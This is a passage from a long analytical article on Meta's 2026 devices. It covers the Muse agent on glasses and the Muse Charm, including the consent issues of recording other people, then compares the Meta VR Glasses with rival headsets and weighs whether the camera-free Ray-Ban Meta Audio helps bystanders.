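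1. The glasses take a picture of the poster and send it, with her request, through her phone to her agent in Meta's cloud.
2. Muse reads the date, checks her calendar and looks for seats through Ticketmaster. She has walked on by now.
3. Muse finds two seats and asks her to approve the purchase.
4. She agrees, Muse pays, and it reports back through the speakers in the glasses or on her phone.

The main change is that the user no longer has to wait for the answer. A four-minute delay makes a spoken assistant useless for conversation, but it is fine for an agent buying tickets because the user can do something else in the meantime. Muse could also speak without being asked, for example if the concert moves to another day. It would then have to decide when to interrupt, and a voice in the ear during a conversation is harder to ignore than a message on a phone.

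The weak point is approving the purchase, because on most of Meta's glasses she would have to listen to the price, the fees and the seat locations one at a time instead of comparing them at a glance on a screen. People who find that tedious may say yes without really listening, or take out their phones, in which case the glasses have saved them very little. The Meta Ray-Ban Display suits this step better because it can show the details in the lens.

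A phone can do almost all of this. She could photograph the poster, send the picture to Muse and put the phone away, and the agent would do the same work in the cloud. The glasses save her perhaps ten seconds and leave her hands free, which matters if she is carrying shopping or pushing a stroller, but much less if she is standing at a bus stop with her phone already out. She needs her phone with her either way because, as Siegler points out, Meta's glasses still depend on an iPhone or an Android device.

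The case for Muse may be stronger in the VR operating system. Someone watching a film in VR can't easily look at a phone, so an agent inside the display would let them get a question answered or order dinner without taking the device off. Meta hasn't yet sold a device that anyone could use to test this.

### Why carry another device?

Meta presents the Charm as the quickest way to reach Muse for someone who isn't wearing glasses. "One press. Then ask for anything," Meta promises, with no apps to open. Hutchinson reads this as a way for people to hand over tasks as they think of them, which could make the agent more useful. This is plausible, because people forget small errands before writing them down, and the agent can only help with errands it has been given.

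But the time saved is small. If the Charm is five seconds faster than unlocking a phone and opening the app, someone who uses it 20 times a day saves less than two minutes. Many phones also have a button that the owner can set to open an app, which reduces the saving further.

Siegler writes that everything the Charm does "is better done elsewhere", on a Mac, an iPhone or an Apple Watch. The watch is an awkward comparison for Meta because it looks a lot like the Charm and, according to Siegler, is slimmer and more capable. It is also worn on the wrist, so its owner doesn't have to find it in a bag.

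Meta doesn't really answer him with the examples on its product page. In them, the Charm warns of a rainy weekend, offers a cheaper flight to Rome and reminds its owner to bring the cake to a friend's birthday. These are good uses of an agent, but all of them would work as phone notifications, and people would probably prefer a bigger screen for changing a flight.

The better argument for the Charm is that people can leave their phones at home. Someone who goes for a run or out to dinner with only a Charm can still ask Muse to move a meeting, without having Instagram within reach. But most people need their phones for maps, tickets and payments when they go out, and the Charm adds little for someone already carrying a phone.

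Charm owners still need a phone. Setting up the device takes a phone and two apps, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026). The free mobile service ends after a year. If a plan then cost $10 a month, someone who kept the Charm for three years would spend $539 in total. In June, Meta launched its own range of camera glasses, which start at $299, the same price as the Charm, but need a phone's connection.

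Meta has its own reasons to sell the Charm. Siegler traces Meta's attempts to end its dependence on the iPhone, beginning with the HTC First, a "Facebook phone" that failed in 2013. He describes the Charm as Meta's first device since then that doesn't need tethering to a phone, and compares its free service to the mobile connection that came with the first Kindle so that it would simply work. He thinks the Charm's sales hardly matter because the device signals where Meta is going. This is a fair account of Meta's strategy, but it doesn't give customers a reason to spend $299.

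Siegler expects a Muse phone to follow. He writes that Andrew Bosworth, in a Bloomberg podcast about the Charm, neither confirmed nor denied that Meta would make one. If Meta does, it will have accepted much of the skeptics' case, since the obvious reason to build a phone is that people want a larger screen and more to do on it than talk to an agent.

### The AI Pin, the r1 and the recorders

Two startups tried to sell similar devices in 2024. Humane's AI Pin clipped to the wearer's clothes, answered spoken questions and could project text onto a palm. It cost $699 plus a monthly subscription. Rabbit's r1, a small orange box with a screen and a button, cost $199 and was supposed to operate other companies' services for its owner, much as Muse does.

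The r1 and the Humane Pin both did badly. Digital Trends' *The Plaud Note is the first AI gadget* recalls that the site's reviewer called the r1 "the worst gadget I've ever reviewed", and that Humane was struggling with returns of the Pin. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its business to HP and discontinued the Pin. Tsai (2026) lists this in *Muse Charm* as part of the background to Meta's launch. Pins already sold soon lost their connection to Humane's servers, and with it nearly all their functions.

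Meta has fixed some of what went wrong with the Pin and the r1. The r1 was marketed as an agent before AI models were good enough to be one, whereas Siegler thinks Muse and a few rivals, such as OpenAI's Dots, "finally feel close". Meta also sells the Charm for less than half the price of the Pin and is in no danger of running out of money. But the Charm's independent mobile connection is not new. The Pin had one and the r1 could take a SIM card, yet few people left their phones at home for either device.

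The Charm also depends on remote servers, as the Pin did, and without Muse its small screen would have nothing to show. Meta can afford to run Muse's servers for as long as it likes, but it has dropped hardware before, including its Portal video-calling devices.

AI recorders were better received than other AI gadgets from those years. The Plaud Note, a thin recorder that transcribes and summarizes conversations, was the first AI device that Digital Trends' reviewer thought people should buy. He found it much better than similar phone apps, though he disliked the subscription. BGR's *Mobvoi TicNote Review* says these recorders make "entirely different promises" from the AI Pin's, since they only claim to record and transcribe. A separate device can therefore work better than a phone, but the clearest example did a single job. A device built around a general agent lacks that advantage, because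 a phone already does many jobs.

Note-taking may therefore be the Charm's best feature, but it will have to compete with cheaper dedicated devices such as the Plaud Note Pro, which costs $189.99, about $110 less than the Charm. BGR's *Plaud Note Pro Review* describes an elected councilor using one to summarize council and charity meetings and tell the speakers apart. Muse might also act on the notes, for instance by adding the next meeting to the calendar. No published test yet shows whether the Charm's notes are as accurate as the Plaud's.

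Larger rivals are coming. Siegler writes that OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX have all denied building phones. He infers that they are working on devices that would make the iPhone less central without directly replacing it. Until those go on sale, the Charm competes mainly with recorders, watches and phones.

### Who gets recorded

Meta calls the Charm a "Pocketable AI Agent and Notetaker" in the title of its product page, and a picture there shows the device's screen as it takes live meeting notes. To write these notes, Muse has to process what everyone in the room says, though only one of them chose to use it.

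The others may get very little warning. The screen shows that the Charm is taking notes, but it is about 2 inches across, and someone on the far side of a table can't read it. They may not see the screen if the Charm is lying face down or hanging from a bag, and they may not suspect a cartoon character on a keychain. A phone on the table can record a meeting just as secretly, but Meta is selling the Charm with recording as a main use.

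Other note-taking tools show that design affects whether people know they are being recorded and can be asked first. Some tools join a video call as a visible extra participant. A user of Plaud's desktop app wrote on longform.social that it gives no such sign. When he first used it, it started recording by default before he could ask the other person's permission, and he then switched it to manual. This is one user's experience with a different product.

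It is unclear what, if anything, Meta tells Charm owners about getting consent. Where the law requires everyone to agree to a recording, the owner has to get that agreement. Some places may not leave this to the owner. Hutchinson reports that the UK Parliament's new ban covers smart glasses and other wearable devices that can record. It might therefore apply to a Charm on a wrist strap.

Consent also involves what happens to the notes later. Like the dinner guest with the nut allergy, a colleague who mentions an illness in a meeting has no say over what someone else's agent stores. Meta could at least have the Charm announce aloud that it is taking notes, so people could object before saying anything private.

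## Whether light VR glasses can succeed where headsets did not

The Meta VR Glasses have to do better than Meta's Quest headsets, which have been on sale since 2019 but which many people don't want to wear. The glasses weigh about a fifth as much, and Meta is marketing them mainly for films, sport and work instead of games. They won't go on sale until spring 2027, but the specifications and a few short demonstrations already give a fair idea of what buyers would gain and lose.

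### How the weight came off the face

A Quest 3 is a whole computer strapped to the head. The VR Glasses keep only the displays, lenses, cameras and sensors in the frame and leave the rest to the puck. Heaney (2026), in *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300*, reports that the glasses do no computing of their own, so every image depends on a round trip along the cable:

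1. Cameras and sensors on the glasses pick up the room, the wearer's hands and the direction of their gaze.
2. The cable, which uses optical fiber and also supplies power, carries this data to the puck.
3. The puck's processor, Qualcomm's Snapdragon Reality Elite, works out how the head and hands have moved.
4. It draws an image for each eye, in full detail only where the wearer is looking. This is called foveated rendering, and it saves a lot of work because people see little detail outside the center of their gaze.
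5. The cable carries the images back to the displays, which refresh up to 120 times a second.

The displays are micro-OLED panels, which are very small and need no backlight because each pixel produces its own light. Pancake lenses in front of them bounce light back and forth so that the panels can sit close to the eyes. The frame is a magnesium alloy, and it stays cool enough without a fan because it has no processor inside.

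The puck weighs about 300 grams, according to Gizchina's *Meta VR Glasses Weigh 100g and Get IMAX Enhanced Certification* (2026). With the 100-gram glasses, the wearer carries about 400 grams, plus the cable. Meta says the glasses are five times lighter than a Quest 3, which puts the Quest at roughly 500 grams. So Meta has cut the weight on the face by 80% but the total weight by only about 20%.

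Weight on the face matters much more than weight in a pocket. A headset hangs in front of the eyes, so its strap has to press it against the head, while 300 grams in a pocket feels like a heavy phone. Apple's Vision Pro already keeps its battery off the head, connected by a cable, but the headset still weighs about 600 grams.

100 grams is still heavy for glasses, though. The Ray-Ban Meta Audio weighs 43 grams. The VR Glasses have no head strap, so their weight rests on the nose and ears. Android Central's *Meta made a VR headset that's 83% lighter and 60% smaller* reports that they come in two sizes with adjustable nose pads and that prescription lenses attach with magnets.

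The puck's battery lasts up to three hours when playing video, long enough for nearly every film but not for a transatlantic flight unless the seat has a power outlet. The puck has 128 gigabytes of storage, a quarter of what a $600 Quest 3 offers, although buyers can add up to a terabyte with a memory card.

Leaving out the puck is possible but expensive. Snap's Specs, augmented-reality glasses with transparent lenses, need no cable or separate computer and cost $2,195. Heaney (2026), in *Snap Specs Hands-On*, found their tracking impressive but their optics rough. Pero (2026), in *Meta VR Glasses Hands-On*, called the Specs "jittery at best" and suggested that the puck was why Meta's glasses ran so much more smoothly. He found the puck, which clips to a belt, fairly inoffensive.

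### Eyes, fingers and a tabletop keyboard

To open an app, the wearer looks at it and pinches two fingers together, much as on a Vision Pro. To scroll, they make a fist and slide the thumb across the top. Pero first had to calibrate the glasses by looking at a series of dots and pinching each one. *Meta VR Glasses hands-on* (Bell, 2026) calls the eye and hand controls "so much better than a controller" in its headline.

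That is easier to believe for menus than for games. Players using their bare hands have no trigger to squeeze and feel no vibration to confirm a hit, so game studios have to design around this. Android Central's reviewer tried Beat Saber: Flux, a bare-hands version of Meta's best-known VR game, and found that the studio had considerably changed how it plays.

The glasses can run every existing Quest game, but many of those games need controllers, which Meta doesn't include. Quest 3 and 3S owners can use the controllers they already have. Newcomers who want to play the full library will pay more than $1,299.99, whether they buy controllers separately or get the bundle Meta plans to sell through some retailers.

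To type, the wearer rests both hands on a table, and the glasses scan the surface and display a virtual keyboard there. Pero had liked this feature on the Quest but found it slightly laggy on the glasses, possibly because of bugs in the demonstration. A small delay is annoying when typing a search and would be much worse when writing a long email. Someone who travels to work could carry a real keyboard, but it would take up some of the bag space that the glasses save.

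Video calls are difficult in VR because the device covers the caller's eyes and no camera faces them from across the desk. Meta's solution is Hologram, which builds a photorealistic likeness of the wearer and animates it using cameras that track their face and eyes. People on an ordinary WhatsApp or Zoom call see the likeness on their screens, while someone else wearing VR Glasses sees it at life size.

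At launch, the life-size version will have depth but show the caller only from the front. Meta wants to turn it into a full 3D figure that people can walk around, and eventually let Quest 3 owners see it too. Scott Stein of CNET found the effect convincing in short demonstrations but noticed some inconsistent movement, according to TWiT's *Meta Unveils New VR Glasses* (2026). That inconsistency could matter more in a long call. Friends may enjoy the novelty, but a laptop camera would probably be better for serious conversations, such as a manager giving someone bad news.

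### A sharper picture in a smaller window

Pixels per degree is the number of pixels across one degree of the wearer's view, which is about the width of a little fingertip at arm's length. The VR Glasses have 37 and the Quest 3 has 25. A person with normal eyesight can distinguish about 60, so both displays look less sharp than the real world.

Multiplying the sharpness by the width of the view should give the number of pixels across it:

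| | Meta VR Glasses | Quest 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published sharpness, in pixels per degree | 37 | 25 |
| Horizontal field of view | 70° | 110° |
| Sharpness × field of view | 2,590 pixels | 2,750 pixels |
| Pixels each panel actually has across | 2,412 | 2,064 |
| Average sharpness (actual pixels ÷ field of view) | 34 | 19 |

The multiplication gives more pixels than either panel has. Most likely, the lenses pack pixels more tightly in the center of the view and the published figures describe the center. This would also explain why Android Central lists the Quest 3 at only 20 pixels per degree, which is close to its average. The VR Glasses are about 50% sharper by the published figures and about 80% sharper by the averages.

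Most of that gain comes from the narrower view. The new panels have about 21% more pixels than the Quest 3's, but Meta spreads them over less than half the area, 70 by 66 degrees instead of 110 by 96.

The glasses' horizontal field of view is 40 degrees narrower than the Quest 3's, though some descriptions make the loss look smaller. Android Central puts the glasses at 85 degrees, 25 fewer than the Quest 3, but 85 is close to the 87 degrees that Heaney lists for the diagonal, while the Quest's 110 is horizontal. The "5K" figure is the combined width of the two panels. Both eyes see the same film, so the picture is at most about 2,400 pixels wide.

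How much the narrower view matters depends on what the wearer is doing. A 27-inch monitor on a desk takes up about 50 degrees of a person's view. A virtual screen of that size would be about 1,850 pixels wide on the VR Glasses and 1,250 on the Quest 3. A Full HD film is 1,920 pixels wide, so the glasses can show nearly all of its detail, and the whole screen fits within their view. But in a game, a Quest 3 player will see an opponent running in from the left sooner, because the headset shows more of the scene to each side.

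The glasses are also open at the sides and bottom, so the wearer can see the room around the display unless they attach optional light blockers. Heaney expects VR with the blockers on to feel "far less immersive" than on a Quest, and notes the irony that VR may be the weakest use of a product called VR Glasses. He thinks the device will work best without the blockers, when video of the room fills the display and blends into the real room around it.

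### Meta's case: comfort, films and sport

Meta is aiming at adults, whereas the Quest became most popular with children and teenagers. It plans to advertise the glasses as "a cinema, a courtside seat, and a workspace in one device". Games come last in the list of uses in Meta's announcement, as *Meta Connect 2026* points out. The content and features announced so far are:

- **Films:** selected Disney+ films in 3D from November 2026, and 3D releases in 2027 with Lightstorm Vision, a company of the director James Cameron. The glasses are the first VR device with IMAX Enhanced certification, which lets them show some films in IMAX's picture format.
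- **Streaming services:** Prime Video, YouTube, ESPN, Plex and Crunchyroll, among others.
- **Sport:** more than 100 live events a year.
- **Games:** more than 75 that people can play with their hands at launch, including Ace Attorney VR and Two Point Hospital VR, as well as Xbox Cloud Gaming and the Quest library.
- **Work:** several large virtual screens, and a USB-C connection for a laptop or phone.

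The argument that discomfort held VR back is plausible. Pero, who likes the Quest, complains that headsets are heavy, get warm and leave marks on the forehead. People will put up with that for a 20-minute game, but a film lasts two hours and a basketball game even longer. If Meta is right, its earlier headsets were too uncomfortable to show whether people want to watch films and sport in VR.

Some of this content is not new, however. Meta was already offering Quest owners 52 free live NBA games with "courtside views" before the VR Glasses existed, according to *Watch shows, teams and streams in your own immersive theater*. The games did not make the Quest a mass-market way to watch basketball. Meta can blame the headset's weight, and the new glasses will test that explanation well because they are far lighter and show much the same sport.

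However light they are, VR Glasses serve only one person at a time. A family of four can share a television, but would need $5,200 worth of glasses to watch a film together. The device makes most sense for people who watch alone, such as frequent travelers or people in small apartments. According to TWiT's summary of Stein's comments, films they have bought on other platforms may not play on it.

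The case for the glasses is weakest for work. At 1,850 pixels across, a virtual monitor has about the detail of a basic office screen, so small text will look softer than on a good laptop. Three monitors side by side would span about 150 degrees, twice what the wearer can see at once, so the wearer would have to turn their head to check the outer ones. They would still be better than a single laptop screen for some jobs, and nobody in the next seat can read them. Gizchina found the idea of private screens on a plane or in a coffee shop more convincing than most pitches for working in VR.

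### What people who tried them found

Every published test so far has been a short demonstration on devices that Meta supplied. The reviewers nonetheless agree on a good deal.

Pero tried the glasses for 20 minutes in a dim room at Connect. He watched part of a Billie Eilish concert and a clip of the New York Knicks, played Beat Saber and streamed the racing game Forza. He found the picture sharp, without the fuzziness he knew from the Quest 3, and the eye tracking quick and accurate. He felt none of the usual fatigue. The glasses let in more light than a Quest, and he wanted to try them in full sun, which would be a much harder test and matters to anyone hoping to use them by an airplane window.

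Hamish Hector tried Meta's VR glasses for 30 minutes before the public announcement. The headline of his TechRadar article, *I’ve worn the Meta VR Glasses*, calls them "easily the best VR headset since the Oculus Quest 2", but the article itself says more cautiously that they "could be" the best he has used. Lance Ulanoff described a 45-minute session in TechRadar's *Meta's VR glasses gave me something Vision Pro and Galaxy XR haven't*, published on 5 November. He praised their comfort and wished he didn't have to take them off.

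Others noticed more of the compromises. Bell called the device "more portable but less immersive" than a new Quest would have been. Android Central's reviewer found the view narrower than a Quest's but wider than that of the best smart glasses. Stein liked the fit but thought the hand and eye tracking could be more accurate, which differs from Pero's experience. Eye tracking can work better for some people than for others, so a few good demonstrations don't guarantee it will work for every buyer.

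The sessions that Pero, Hector and Ulanoff describe total 95 minutes. None of the three writers could find out whether the nose pads hurt after two hours, whether the puck gets hot in a pocket or whether the cable snags on an armrest. Demonstrations also present VR at its best, because the novelty is strongest in the first half hour and the company chooses what to show. The Vision Pro amazed people when it launched, as Android Central recalls, but its weight and price then put many of them off.

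Pero loved the hardware and called the improvement in comfort "a game changer", but he doubted two of the main uses Meta is selling. He didn't expect to use glasses as his main way of watching things and couldn't imagine choosing to work in them, except perhaps on a plane. Some readers of Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, were doubtful about the hardware itself. The site took the title of its *Looks like two steps back for VR to me* from one reader's comment.

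### What the money buys elsewhere

In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the glasses would cost less than $1,000. The final price is $1,299.99, and *Meta Connect 2026* links the increase to the rising cost of chips and memory. The glasses cost more than twice as much as a Quest 3 but still far less than Apple's headset.

| Device | US price | Picture | Main differences from the VR Glasses |
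|---|---|---|---|
| Meta VR Glasses | $1,299.99 | 37 pixels per degree; 70° × 66° | On sale in spring 2027; controllers extra |
| Apple Vision Pro | About $3,500 | About 34 pixels per degree | About 600 grams on the head |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | About half the Vision Pro's price | Micro-OLED | 545 grams; fewer games |
| Steam Frame | $1,059 | About 25 pixels per degree; 110° × 110° | Made for PC games; shows the room only in black and white |
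| Quest 3 | $599.99 | 25 pixels per degree; 110° × 96° | Same library; about 500 grams; controllers included |
| Quest 3S | From $349.99 | Less sharp than the Quest 3 | Cheapest way into the same library |
| Xreal Aura | Not announced by late September | 70° diagonal | Transparent lenses; Google's Android XR software |
| Basic display glasses | From about $300 | Narrower view | Show a picture from a phone or laptop |

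The Steam Frame is the obvious alternative for people who mainly play games. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, began selling it in September through a lottery for reservations. It costs $241 less than the VR Glasses, plays over 100 approved games by itself and can stream the entire Steam catalog from a PC. Unlike the VR Glasses, it cannot track hands.

The headline comparisons in reviews rely heavily on the Vision Pro, which makes Meta's price look good. Meta's glasses offer a similar picture at a sixth of the weight and little more than a third of the price, which is impressive engineering. But not many people bought a Vision Pro, so beating it doesn't prove that there is a large market for the glasses.

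Display glasses are a more serious competitor to Meta's glasses as a portable cinema. They resemble thick sunglasses and show the picture from a phone or laptop on a virtual screen. They don't have Meta's games, hand tracking or Holograms, and the screen is smaller, but someone who only wants to watch films on a train can buy a pair for about $1,000 less. Xreal, one of the best-known makers, has also been preparing a closer rival, the Aura, which has a puck with the same Qualcomm processor as Meta's. Heaney considers it essentially the same kind of product, with a smaller field of view and lenses that can't completely block out the background.

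Meta announced the price of its glasses half a year before they go on sale and has not opened preorders, which gives rivals months to respond. Xreal, for example, can set the Aura's price knowing what Meta will charge. But the early announcement gives game studios time to adapt their games to hand control, which Meta needs them to do.

### What happens to Quest

The VR Glasses run the same operating system as the Quest 3, and Android Central describes them as essentially a Quest without the name. A studio can sell the same game to owners of either device, which makes it easier for Meta to keep both products. The glasses will show the game at a higher resolution.

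Every Quest 3 owner has controllers, but a studio can't assume that a VR Glasses owner does. It can design a game for hand control so that everyone can play, or require controllers and lose some of the new buyers. If the glasses sell well, small studios will probably favor slower puzzle and strategy games that suit hand control, and people who bought a Quest for shooting and boxing games may find less to play.

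The Quest's lower price protects it from competition with the VR Glasses for now. A family can buy three Quest 3S headsets for less than one pair of the glasses, and children can enjoy Beat Saber at less than 37 pixels per degree. The risk to the Quest comes from Meta's own priorities, since the company has closed studios and plans fewer VR devices. Most likely, the Quest will remain the cheaper line for games, while the glasses will go to adults with more to spend. The next Quest's price and launch games will show how committed Meta still is to it.

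### Figures that would settle it

Sales will get the most attention, but Meta may not publish them. Reality Labs' revenue gives outsiders a rough guide. The division took in $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as 340,000 pairs of the glasses would bring in at full price. If its revenue barely moves in the middle of 2027, the glasses are not selling in large numbers.

Headsets have often sold reasonably well and then gone unused, so use after the first few months matters more than early sales. The most useful figure would be how many owners still wear the glasses every week after three months. The length of a typical film session would test the claim about comfort, because people whose noses hurt will stop after half an hour. Meta could also publish the share of buyers who never owned a Quest. If most buyers already had one, Meta will have sold an upgrade to existing customers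 rather than attracted people who disliked headsets.

If the glasses fail, these numbers would also help explain why. If owners watch whole films and keep coming back but few people buy the glasses, the price is the likely problem, and a cheaper second version could fix it. If people buy them but lose interest within weeks, weight was never the main obstacle to using VR. The first outcome looks more likely from what reviewers have found so far. A fairly small group of travelers and VR enthusiasts would find the glasses comfortable and use them a lot, but most households would not pay the price for a screen only one person can watch.

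## Whether glasses without a camera answer the objection

Critics object to the camera in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which many people already wear in public. Ray-Ban Meta Audio, the company's first smart glasses without a camera, went on sale in the United States on 13 October for $349. Wearers can't film strangers with them, but how much that helps people nearby depends on who buys them and whether others can tell them from the ones with cameras.

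### What the wearer gains and gives up

The glasses play music, take calls and answer spoken questions. They have no features that Meta's camera glasses lack, according to Android Central's *Meta now has over 100 different AI glasses styles*. They come in two frames, the retro Clubmaster and the rectangular Burbank, with 23 combinations of color and lens. They weigh 43 grams, compared with 51.5 to 53.8 grams for the models with a camera, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag*. People who wear glasses all day may well notice that 17% to 20% reduction.

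The battery lasts up to 12 hours, compared with nine for the new camera model. The figures may not be directly comparable, because Gangwar describes the 12 hours as listening time and the nine may assume a different mix of uses. The charging case brings the total to 48 hours, according to the Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE's *「Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3)」本日発売、カメラやAI、音声機能を強化* (2026), while Gangwar says it adds another 48.

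Without a camera, the wearer can't take photos or ask about anything in view. Once Muse is available on the glasses, the woman who wanted tickets for the concert on the poster could still ask it to get them, but she would have to read out the band's name and the date. That would be a small nuisance, but she couldn't do the same with a menu in a language she can't read. A blind wearer would lose the spoken descriptions, which are the strongest argument for the camera.

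Some of the features Meta plans for its glasses would also work less well without a camera. According to the joint announcement in 24matins' *EssilorLuxottica et Meta continuent de développer la catégorie des lunettes IA* (2026), Meta and EssilorLuxottica promise advice on training and nutrition, as well as directions for cyclists and people using public transport. Spoken directions work well, but an agent could comment on a meal only if the wearer described it.

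### The cameras Meta kept

At the same event, Meta released Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3), the third generation of its camera glasses, starting at $449. They have slimmer arms than the second generation and an extra hour of battery life. The 12-megapixel camera records 3K video and can take a burst of photos so the wearer can choose the best. CoRRiENTE reports that the six microphones cut more than 90% of background noise. A new action button calls up the assistant or performs another task the wearer chooses.

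The frames include a cat-eye shape called Zena and the Wayfarer in two sizes. Ray-Ban's 90th anniversary is marked by the addition of the Aviator, which had never been sold as smart glasses. In Japan, a limited anniversary edition of the Aviator with a beige frame and Transitions lenses costs ¥103,180, about 31% more than the cheapest Gen 3 pair there.

The camera glasses have the "same privacy controls" as before, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses*. That matters more to bystanders than the option to buy glasses without a camera, because Meta did little for people who meet a wearer with one.

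Meta's prices also don't encourage people to choose glasses without a camera. Android Authority reported that the Meta Adventurer started at $299 with a 12-megapixel camera and six microphones. It now comes in a $249 version. The cheapest Meta glasses therefore have a camera, and buyers who don't want one pay $100 more, though the Ray-Ban name surely accounts for part of the difference. An Adventurer without a camera, priced below $249, would be a better sign that Meta wants camera-free glasses to be popular.

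Buyers outside the United States may not yet have the option of glasses without a camera. Gen 3 went on sale in Japan on 24 September, but the Audio won't arrive there until 2027. CoRRiENTE also reports that Meta plans to bring its Ray-Ban and Oakley camera glasses to a dozen more markets in late 2026, including Poland, Israel and Indonesia.

The Meta Ray-Ban Display, which also has a camera, is rolling out more slowly. It was to start with preorders in France, Italy and Germany, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *EssilorLuxottica*. Only selected shops in nine cities across its five new countries were to carry it at first, including shops in London, Toronto, Paris and Munich.

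### Glasses that help people hear

The optional Hearing Enhancement feature makes the microphones useful to some people who may never use an AI assistant. The microphones pick up the voice of the person in front of the wearer, the software amplifies it, and the speakers above the ears play it back immediately. The feature is for adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss. The joint announcement says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and Meta planned to release it in the United States before the end of 2026.

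Buyers can pay $149 once for the feature, which brings the total with the Audio to $498, or get it with a Meta One subscription. The feature works on all the new glasses and a few older ones, so it isn't a reason to choose the Audio over a pair with a camera.

Android Central's reviewer tried it with earplugs in and was impressed by how much more easily he could hear a Meta employee. But earplugs imitate hearing loss poorly because they make everything quieter, whereas people who lose hearing with age often miss mainly the high-pitched sounds that distinguish consonants. The reviewer wanted to see how it worked for someone with real hearing loss.

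Apple has offered a similar feature on its AirPods Pro earbuds since 2024 at no extra charge. Unlike earbuds, glasses leave the ears open, and a person wearing them at dinner doesn't look as if they are listening to music. Meta's partner also competes with it. Six days after Connect, EssilorLuxottica (2026) announced Nuance Audio Plus, the next generation of its own hearing glasses.

### Why Meta dropped the camera

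Meta says audio is the most used function of its Ray-Ban glasses, so it made a pair for people who mainly want audio. In the joint announcement, Francesco Milleri, the head of EssilorLuxottica, says the companies worked on the product for years.

Many reviewers saw the glasses without a camera as a response to the backlash. Gangwar says so in the headline, as does Henderson (2026) in *Meta responds to smart glasses concerns by ditching the camera*. The subheading of Campbell (2026), *Meta announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera*, reads "That's one way to avoid the whole surreptitious recording issues." Android Central gave Meta's reason but added that the company was clearly also responding to its privacy problems.

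The technology journalist Joanna Stern, who saw the glasses a week before Connect, asked Zuckerberg about this in a video interview that she released with *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview* (2026). He replied that the product was already in development. Heer (2026), in *‘Mark’*, thought this avoided the question. Heer writes that Stern had asked about privacy concerns over face-worn cameras in general, but Zuckerberg replied as if she had asked whether Meta had developed the glasses in the past two months to answer recent criticism.

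Zuckerberg is almost certainly right about the timing. Two months is too short to design, test and manufacture new smart glasses, and Meta had hinted at a version without a camera in June, before the worst of the summer's criticism. But Heer is also right that this settles very little, because people were already objecting to the camera on Google Glass in 2013. A company could spend years on camera-free glasses because it knew that some customers would never wear a camera.

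Meta's usage figures don't rule this out. If most owners mainly listen, a pair without a camera might sell, but that doesn't explain why Meta waited five years after its first camera glasses to make one. How often people use a feature is also a weak guide to what they want. Someone may listen to podcasts every day, take one video a week and still have bought the glasses for the video.

The joint announcement mentions privacy only in describing Private Processing, a planned way of handling requests in the cloud. Meta has a commercial reason not to say more, because advertising the Audio as the pair that protects other people's privacy would mean conceding that its other glasses don't.

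### Telling the frames apart

A bystander benefits most from camera-free glasses if they can recognize them. The two Audio frames differ a good deal in this respect.

| Frame | Sold as | Camera | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clubmaster | Ray-Ban Meta Audio | No | Retro; very different from Meta's other frames |
| Burbank | Ray-Ban Meta Audio | No | Rectangular; close to a Wayfarer |
| Wayfarer | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Yes | The familiar Ray-Ban shape, in two sizes |
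| Zena | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Yes | Cat-eye |
| Aviator | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Yes | Pilot's glasses |
| Adventurer | Meta Glasses | Yes | Square |

The comparisons for the Clubmaster and the Burbank come from Android Central's reviewer, who handled every new pair. He found the Burbank "pretty similar to Wayfarer", and if a professional reviewer of smart glasses thinks so, a passenger across a train is unlikely to tell the two apart. The Clubmaster is a more useful sign that the glasses have no camera, at least to people who know Meta's catalog. That would change if Meta put a camera in the frame, so a promise never to do so would be useful, and easy for Meta to make.

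Up close, people can look for the lens, a small dark circle in a front corner of the camera glasses. Aniessa Navarro couldn't check whether her beautician's glasses had really run out of charge, but she could have looked for a lens. But not everyone can inspect a stranger's face that closely, and a dark lens in a black frame is easy to miss in a bar.

The Burbank may even make covert filming a little easier to explain away. A man filming with his Wayfarers could already say he was only listening to music. Now he can also say that his glasses have no camera, and the other person may have read that Meta sells such a pair. Strangers may also wrongly accuse Burbank owners of filming, though the owners can let them check for a camera.

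### What the microphones still pick up

The Audio's voice features need microphones, so it can still pick up what other people say. But removing the camera would prevent most of the harm to the women in the pickup videos. A voice recording doesn't show commenters a woman's face or body, and it is much less likely to draw a million views or reach her friends.

In a doctor's office or a staff meeting, a recording of what people say can matter more than one of their faces. But Meta's usual comparison with phones is stronger for microphones than for cameras. A phone in a pocket films badly but can record a conversation quite well, so microphones in glasses add less than cameras to what someone determined to record in secret can already do.

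Meta and EssilorLuxottica say the Muse agent is coming to all their smart glasses, at first only in the United States. If it takes notes through the glasses, as it does on the Muse Charm, a wearer could keep a record of every conversation without deciding each time to start one. Removing the camera would not prevent this, and the people talking would have even less warning than a Charm on the table gives them.

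### Who will buy them

Early reviews were good. Bell (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review*, praised the sound and the much longer battery life and called normal-looking glasses with both "a win for everyone". The Tom's Guide reviewer, in *I've been testing Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses for 72 hours*, was not very impressed at first but came to think Meta was right to drop the camera. She found the glasses unexciting and suspected this was why she liked them. Three days is long enough to judge the sound and fit, but not to tell whether she will miss the camera on vacation.

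Bell's "everyone" includes bystanders only if people buy camera-free glasses in place of ones with a camera. Someone who buys the Audio instead of earbuds doesn't reduce the number of cameras in public. Even if one in five of the 7 million pairs of smart glasses Meta sold in 2025 had come without a camera, 5.6 million would still have had one.

The people most likely to buy glasses without a camera are those who gave bystanders the least reason to worry. Christian Eisenbarth, the videographer, never wore his glasses outside for fear of looking like a creep. He could wear the Audio in the street without that fear, but he wasn't filming strangers before. A man who gets views by secretly filming women has no use for glasses without a camera. The number of covert videos will therefore probably fall by much less than the share of glasses with cameras.

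Glasses without a camera are still useful. They let considerate people use smart glasses without imposing a camera on their friends, and employers or hosts could ask people to wear this kind instead of banning smart glasses. If enough buyers preferred them, Meta would also have a commercial reason to put fewer cameras in its frames.

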